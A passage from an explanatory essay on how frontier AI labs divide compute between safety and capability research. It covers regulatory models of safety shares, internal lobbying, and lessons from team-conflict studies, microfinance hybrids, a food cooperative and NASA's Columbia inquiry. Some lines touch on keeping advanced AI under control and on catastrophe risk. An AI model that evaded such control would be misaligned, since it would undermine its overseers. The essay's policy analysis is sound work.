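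The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If the regulator allows customers to lose three times as much, capability research becomes the better source of compute even when customers could use every freed chip, because customers have so little compute left to give up. Capability research is also the better source if it starts with more than 64% of the lab's compute, since a small cut then causes little delay. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that such a lab should take the extra safety compute from capability research. But the 73% includes use by free users and employees, so capability research's share may have been below 64%.

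Gan therefore broadly agrees with Larsen and Dean about where a research-heavy lab should take chips from, but not about how it should use them. Gan's regulator wants more safety knowledge, while Larsen and Dean mainly want to slow capability research, so their proposal can allocate most of the chips to serving customers.

### How far to trust the 51%

The fall from 75% to 51% depends mostly on how productive Gan assumes safety research to be, and there is little evidence for that assumption. The AI Futures Project had given 75% as the risk at full speed and 40% as the risk under a good system of safety cases, "for the sake of example". Gan treated the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, then calculated how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to lower the risk that far. If the pause lowered the risk only to 50%, the same kind of schedule would leave it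 at 58% instead of 51%, and if the pause lowered it to 30%, the schedule would leave it at 43%.

A pessimist about alignment would assume that safety research is much less productive. In one variant, it is a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers are unchanged. The risk at full speed is then 98%, and a constant safety share of 14.5% lowers it by only about one percentage point.

Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts, perhaps because an AI still under control can help align its successors. Many people who worry about superintelligence think the worst danger begins at that point. In a variant where the danger continues, the same constant share leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99%. In the model, regulation applies to a single lab, and its rivals are represented only by the 12-month deadline, so they cannot react to what the lab does.

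The choice between the two sources is less sensitive to some of these assumptions. Changing the starting risk doesn't affect the break-even point, and continuing danger barely changes it. How one values customers' services matters much more. The compute should come from customers if an extra chip is worth nearly as much to a customer who already has plenty, and from capability research if the value of extra chips falls quickly. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what the choice depends on than for predicting how many lives a rule would save.

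Gan also tested what a regulator loses by fixing shares before knowing how well safety research works. The loss was at most 0.3 percentage points of risk unless safety research also advanced capabilities. If a unit of safety compute advanced capabilities a fifth as much as a unit of capability compute, the ratio the AI Futures Project assumed, the loss was about five to eight points. A regulator who knew about this side effect could have set a bigger safety share, because capabilities would have arrived sooner and customers would have lost less. In this model, knowing how much safety work helps capabilities is therefore more useful than knowing exactly how productive it is.

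### What a fixed share would change inside a lab

None of these proposed shares is in force. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies agreed to in September 2026 requires internal safety teams and independent auditors, but Gan notes that it doesn't reserve any compute for safety research. The effect of a mandatory share on a lab's internal politics can therefore only be predicted from theory.

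A precise fixed share should end the quarterly lobbying over safety's total, which OpenAI's vague promise of 20% did not. The lobbying model from earlier gives an idea of how much difference this could make. Suppose five safety teams and five capability teams compete for compute worth V. Each thinks the other agendas in its own camp are worth 80% as much as its own, and those in the opposite camp 20%. In a contest among n teams, each team's lobbying is V/n² times the sum, over all its competitors, of the fraction of value it thinks would be lost if that competitor won. With all ten in one contest, each spends

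(V/100) × (4 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.8) = 0.048V,

for a total of 0.48V. Now suppose a rule gives each camp half the compute. Each team competes only with the other four in its camp, for a prize of V/2, and spends

(V/50) × (4 × 0.2) = 0.016V.

The total falls by two-thirds, to 0.16V. But if all ten teams are selfish, the rule reduces the total only from 0.9V to 0.8V, because they lobby just as hard against colleagues in their own camp. A fixed share would therefore help most at a lab whose staff want the same outcome and disagree mainly about whether safety or capability research will bring it about.

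The dispute may then shift to what counts as safety research. A lab with 100 units of compute and a safety minimum of 25 might already spend five units on work that only improves safety and 15 on work that improves both safety and capabilities. The lab would have to find another five units if the mixed work counts, and another 20 if it doesn't. That difference is 15% of the lab's compute, so people will lobby hard over the definition.

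Such a dispute could divide safety researchers who had argued together for a larger safety budget. Those doing the mixed work would want it to count as safety research, and so would the head of capability research. Interpretability researchers might want a strict definition, because the lab would then have to find more chips for work like theirs.

A cap on capability research can also restrict safety work. Under Larsen and Dean's rule, mixed work counts as capability research, so a safety researcher training models to follow instructions more reliably would have to compete with the next big training run for part of the 20%. Westover and Sheffield suggest that if their definition proves too hard to apply, a regulator could stop exempting narrow safety work from the cap. This would make the rule easier to enforce, but all safety research would compete with capability research for a much smaller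 pool, and the quarterly lobbying would return with more at stake.

Under the AI Futures Project's publication rule, staff would argue about what may stay secret instead of what counts as safety. Researchers who want credit for their work would probably welcome a duty to publish, especially at Google DeepMind, where some have complained of long delays. Managers who protect the lab's methods would have reason to keep the newest models out of experiments that must be published, so safety teams might get plenty of chips but only older models to study.

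A lab can also meet a compute target without doing much good. Shah's team at Google DeepMind, by his own estimate, needed people much more than chips. If a regulator suddenly required Google to give safety research a quarter of its compute, his few dozen researchers might have to run huge experiments of little value to use it up. A low starting share that rises every year would give labs time to hire. It would also give staff a date to reopen the argument about the total.

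People who think the other side's work is harmful would still be unhappy. A safety minimum would let the race continue, and a 20% cap would take more than two-thirds of the chips from colleagues who believe falling behind is dangerous. If only one lab adopted the cap, many of those colleagues could move to a rival. A law covering every American frontier lab would leave them fewer places to go, so more would probably stay and argue about the rule.

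## Evidence from other organisations with a mission

If more people at a lab stay and argue, the effect on their work should depend on what they argue about. Psychologists and economists have studied this in ordinary workplaces for decades. Some of their findings apply to AI labs better than others, because the people they studied had less money at stake than AI researchers and seldom thought a bad decision could end in catastrophe.

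### What teams argue about

*Why Differences Make a Difference* (1999), by Karen Jehn, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, is one of the best-known field studies of differing values. It surveyed 92 work teams at a household removals company and compared their answers with supervisors' ratings and performance records such as on-time delivery, according to a summary by Stanford GSB (1999), the business school where Neale taught.

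Differences in knowledge and experience improved a team's performance by prompting arguments about the work. Differences in values, meaning disagreement about what the team's real task, goal or mission should be, caused personal quarrels as well. According to the summary, these may be the most damaging differences. Teams gained more from their members' varied knowledge when those members agreed on values.

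This is some of the best evidence that a shared mission helps. But the study's definition of values includes both goals and beliefs, which the economic models treat separately. Under that definition, a dispute over whether to train a stronger model would be a difference in values, even between researchers who both want safe AI. A lab's staff could therefore share a mission and still have the kind of disagreement that hurt the removals teams.

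The study also covered only one company, and it relied on team members' own accounts of both their values and their quarrels. A team already fighting for some other reason might have concluded that its members wanted different things. Removals teams also learn within days whether the furniture arrived on time, which can settle many of their arguments. Researchers who disagree about how to control a superintelligence may wait years for comparable evidence.

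Later researchers pooled the results of many such studies. *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (De Wit, 2013) combined 116 studies of 8,880 groups. It is a thesis chapter that began as a 2012 article with Lindred Greer and Jehn. *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, by Yuan, Yin and Sun, combined 268 samples and added conflict over status. The table gives the average correlation between each type of conflict and team performance. The examples from AI labs are only a rough fit.

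| Type of conflict | Example from the labs | 2012 analysis | Newer analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: the content and goals of the work | Tworek and Pachocki on continual learning | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Relationship: personal friction | Amodei's distrust of Brockman | −0.16 | −0.28 |
| Process: who does what, and with which resources | Superalignment's requests for chips | −0.15 | −0.33 |
| Status: who ranks above whom | Amodei's demand to report to the board | Not measured | −0.38 |

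These correlations are modest. Even at −0.33, process conflict accounts for only about 11% of the variation in performance. The figure for status is less certain than the others because it comes from only 15 samples.

The correlations vary a lot around these averages, especially for task conflict, meaning arguments about the work itself. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between task conflict and performance has a standard deviation of 0.30 across settings. If it follows a normal distribution, task conflict would go with better performance in about 38% of settings. The same calculation gives about 7% for process conflict and 1% for status conflict. A dispute like the one between Tworek and Pachocki could therefore have helped OpenAI, while executives' fights over who reported to whom probably did not.

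Scarce compute makes it hard to keep disagreements about research from becoming personal. A researcher who thinks her colleagues are wrong about how to align a model must ask for compute to test her idea, and if executives refuse, she may take it personally. In de Wit's analysis, task conflict (disagreement about the work itself) did more harm where it tended to occur alongside personal conflict. His estimates imply that task conflict has no link with team members' satisfaction when the correlation between the two types of conflict is about 0.2, but a correlation of −0.34 with satisfaction when it is 0.6. Labs might reduce this overlap by giving researchers small compute budgets they can use without asking anyone.

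De Wit also found that task conflict was associated with slightly better performance in top management teams and worse performance in teams at lower levels. Yuan and colleagues found no such difference in their larger sample, so De Wit's result is only weak encouragement for labs whose leaders disagree about strategy.

Most of these studies can't establish whether conflict causes poor performance or poor performance causes conflict. The link between them was also stronger when teams rated their own performance, perhaps because unhappy people rate everything lower. The choice of performance measure is also a problem for AI labs. If a lab measures performance by counting launches, a safety researcher whose objections delay a dangerous launch will appear to have hurt performance.

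### Advertised values and observed ones

In *The Value of Corporate Culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) tested whether the values a company advertises predict its performance. They read the websites of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, in 2011, and found that 85% had a section on their culture and 70% advertised integrity. They found no detectable link between the values a company advertised and its profits or market value, though companies that advertised integrity had more satisfied customers.

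The three economists then examined employees' views, using surveys of 410,521 full-time employees at 679 companies by the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers. Employees rated statements from 1 to 5, including "Management's actions match its words". Among listed companies, a one standard deviation increase in the average rating of that statement was associated with a 0.19 standard deviation increase in Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the book value of its assets.

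Contented employees tend to give high ratings to everything, so Guiso and colleagues controlled for answers to a statement that had little to do with integrity, "This is a physically safe place to work". When they used "I can be myself around here" instead, the estimate rose from 0.19 to 0.47. The direction of the link therefore looks more reliable than its size. A prosperous company may also find it easier to keep its promises.

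Market value is a poor measure of success for a company that says it exists to make AI safe, and the study did not measure internal conflict. The survey question still suits the labs well because their staff can compare promises with what happens, as OpenAI's Superalignment researchers could by counting their chips. A promise of scarce compute is harder to keep than a promise to be honest because keeping it takes chips from someone else, so staff learn more about their leaders from whether they keep it.

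Guiso and colleagues also found that integrity ratings were 0.21 standard deviations lower at listed companies than at similar private ones, enough to move a typical company from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. They suggest this may be partly because the chief executive of a listed company has to address investors and employees at once, and each group hears what the other is told. Anthropic's staff, for example, could read both the company's prospectus and Amodei's essay on slowing down.

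These data are not enough to predict that Anthropic's integrity will decline now that it is a listed company. The gap did not appear at companies that had raised venture capital, as Anthropic has. Only two companies in the data went public during the surveys, and the rating fell at one and rose slightly at the other.

### Purpose with a clear direction

*Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim, 2019) found no clear link between the strength of employees' sense of purpose and a company's return on assets or Tobin's q. The study used 456,666 survey responses from 429 listed American companies between 2006 and 2011. It measured purpose by averaging the answers to four statements, including "I'm proud to tell others I work here".

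A further analysis identified two kinds of purposeful company. In one, employees had a sense of purpose and said that their workplace was fun and felt like a family. These companies performed no better than others. In the other, employees had a sense of purpose and said that managers made their expectations clear and knew where the organisation was going and how to get there. Moving from the bottom tenth to the top tenth on this combination of purpose and clarity was associated with a return on assets 3.8 percentage points higher, in a sample where the average return was 10%.

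The link with return on assets disappeared once the economists controlled for the previous year's return, so good results may have made managers seem clear-sighted. The link with Tobin's q weakened but remained. These findings don't independently confirm the study of integrity, because both studies used the Great Place to Work surveys. Companies also had to apply to take part, and those with very unhappy employees probably didn't apply.

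Amodei describes Anthropic's staff as united, which is close to camaraderie. His fortnightly talks may also give staff clarity about the plan, and OpenAI's ranking of its projects may do the same. But clarity does not necessarily reduce friction. Coxon left because of Anthropic's plan, which he seems to have understood well enough.

High pay is another reason for caution. Gartenberg and colleagues found the link between clarity and performance only among middle managers and salaried professionals, not among senior executives, sales staff or hourly workers. IESE Insight suggests that people in the middle ranks work for meaning because they lack the share options that motivate executives. At a frontier lab, a researcher who manages no one may own shares worth millions. In this respect she resembles the executives in the study, whose sense of purpose and clarity did not predict performance.

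Purpose may also vary too little at safety-focused labs to explain much. The average company in the study already scored 4.31 out of 5. ProMarket (2021) notes that the sense of purpose was weaker lower in the hierarchy, but a junior researcher who thinks her work affects human survival probably doesn't need a chief executive to tell her it matters. She may benefit more from a clear explanation of which experiments the lab will fund and why.

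### Two Bolivian lenders

Companies with two aims are a closer comparison. In the 1990s, two Bolivian non-profits that made small loans to poor people turned their lending operations into commercial companies, Banco Solidario (BancoSol) and Caja de Ahorro y Préstamo Los Andes. Each company had to help its borrowers and also earn enough to survive, much as a safety-focused lab has to sell models to pay for research. *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana and Dorado, 2010) compares how the two lenders handled both aims.

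Hardly anyone had experience in commercial microfinance. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Turning a Profit by Helping the Poor* describes politically radical social workers and bankers who had never expected, respectively, to work in a bank or hold meetings in a crowded market. BancoSol hired people from both backgrounds and tried to unite them around its mission. Los Andes mostly hired recent graduates with little work experience, taught them its own way of making loans, and stressed doing the job well.

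BancoSol's staff split into bankers and social workers, and the company later began hiring people it could train itself. Los Andes avoided such a split. Battilana and Dorado concluded that a company with two aims needs a common identity that balances them, and that hiring and training are crucial for creating one early on.

BancoSol relied more on its mission than Los Andes did, and had worse conflict. OpenAI in 2019 looked rather like BancoSol, since its staff formed factions despite its charter. Anthropic recruits people who already like its approach, whereas Los Andes taught its approach to people after hiring them.

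No frontier lab could copy Los Andes completely, because a lab needs people who already know how to train large models, and a rival can hire away anyone it trains by offering several times the salary. Graduates who had learned about AI risk from their employer would also be less likely to notice if the employer was wrong.

Lending has two other advantages that AI research lacks. A good small loan helps the borrower and earns interest, so the same money can serve both aims and then return to the lender. Chip-hours used for a safety experiment can't be recovered, and the result may not be useful to customers. Loan officers also find out fairly soon whether borrowers repay, which gives bankers and social workers a common standard for judging their work. A lab has good measures of its models' capabilities but no measure of safety as simple as a repayment rate.

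Two companies are a small sample, and they differed in more than their hiring. Later research offers the idea some support. Pinz (2024), in *Organizing logic multiplicity in hybrid organizations*, studied 14 microfinance non-profits in Peru and Bolivia and also emphasised organisational culture as a source of stability. But Siwale (2021), in *Failure of Hybrid Organizations*, describes a microfinance organisation that failed partly because of adaptations that successful ones also make.

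### A food cooperative that kept arguing

The Bolivian study treats a split among staff as a problem to prevent. Blake Ashforth and Peter Reingen viewed such splits more favourably in *Functions of Dysfunction* (2014), their study of a natural food cooperative in the United States. The cooperative wanted to live up to its social ideals, but its shop also had to pay its bills. Its members divided into idealists and pragmatists, who repeatedly argued about these aims.

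Many members felt drawn to both aims. Ashforth and Reingen argue that people eased this inner conflict by taking one side and treating the other camp as the source of the opposing concern. An idealist could then demand the purest policy and leave the pragmatists to worry about the accounts. The arguments strained relationships, but decisions favoured first one camp and then the other, so the organisation kept pursuing both aims.

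Something similar may happen at AI labs. A capability researcher might stop thinking much about danger because the safety team does that for her, while a safety researcher can ignore the downsides of a delay. If this is right, the researchers who remain after a lab dissolves its separate safety team might start to take responsibility for safety themselves, or nobody might speak up for it any more. We can't tell from a single cooperative which is more likely at a company with thousands of employees.

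This way of living with conflict works only if the losing side can expect to win again soon. If each decision is independent, a camp that wins half the time has about a 3% chance of losing five in a row, compared with 59% for a camp that wins a tenth of the time. OpenAI's Superalignment team was closer to the second position, so its members had little reason to expect that they would win soon.

Taking turns also requires reversible decisions. A shop that stocks the wrong food can change its order next week, but a lab cannot recall a model once someone has stolen its weights. Researchers who believe that one bad training run could be irreversible will not accept losing one decision in return for winning the next. Share ownership also gives nearly everyone at a lab, including the safety staff, a financial interest in the commercial side winning, and the idealists at the cooperative had no comparable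 interest in their opponents' success.

### NASA's safety staff and their budget

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during the launch 16 days earlier. Engineers wanted images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam.

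Part of the problem was how NASA funded its safety staff. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to create an independent safety office. NASA set one up at its headquarters, but the office had no direct authority over safety staff elsewhere in the agency, who still depended for funding on the programmes and space centres whose work they were supposed to question. During Columbia's last flight, safety representatives attended the management meetings but did little to press the engineers' concerns.

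The board recommended a separate technical authority to set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on any exceptions. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

The NASA case resembles the position of safety teams at the labs more closely than anything in the surveys. Superalignment, for example, depended on executives for its chips, and those executives also had models to train. NASA's experience suggests that a safety office is not enough if the people it oversees control its budget. It also suggests that a lab could make this mistake even if nobody there wanted less safety, since NASA's managers did not want to lose a shuttle.

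The board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have demanded proof that it was safe. OpenAI's planned safety cases would reverse that burden, but reviewers may find it hard to reject a weak case if they depend on the people planning the training run for compute.

An investigation of one disaster can't establish how often accidents happen because safety staff depend on the programmes they oversee for funding. Many organisations probably fund safety in the same way and have had no disaster, so nobody has investigated them. The board also looked at the US Navy's submarine and nuclear reactor programmes, which had strong safety records and more independent technical oversight, but they differed from NASA in many other ways.

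Independence could also do some harm at an AI lab. A separate budget pays for chips, but safety researchers also need early access to the newest models and help from the people who built them. A team that capability researchers see as an outside inspector may get less of both. A lab could try to prevent this by guaranteeing access as well as compute.

A separate budget would also leave the safety staff with a financial interest in the next model. NASA's engineers did not own shares that rose in value when a shuttle launched on time. A lab could pay its safety reviewers entirely in cash, but it would need to pay them enough to turn down a job that comes with shares on the team they review.
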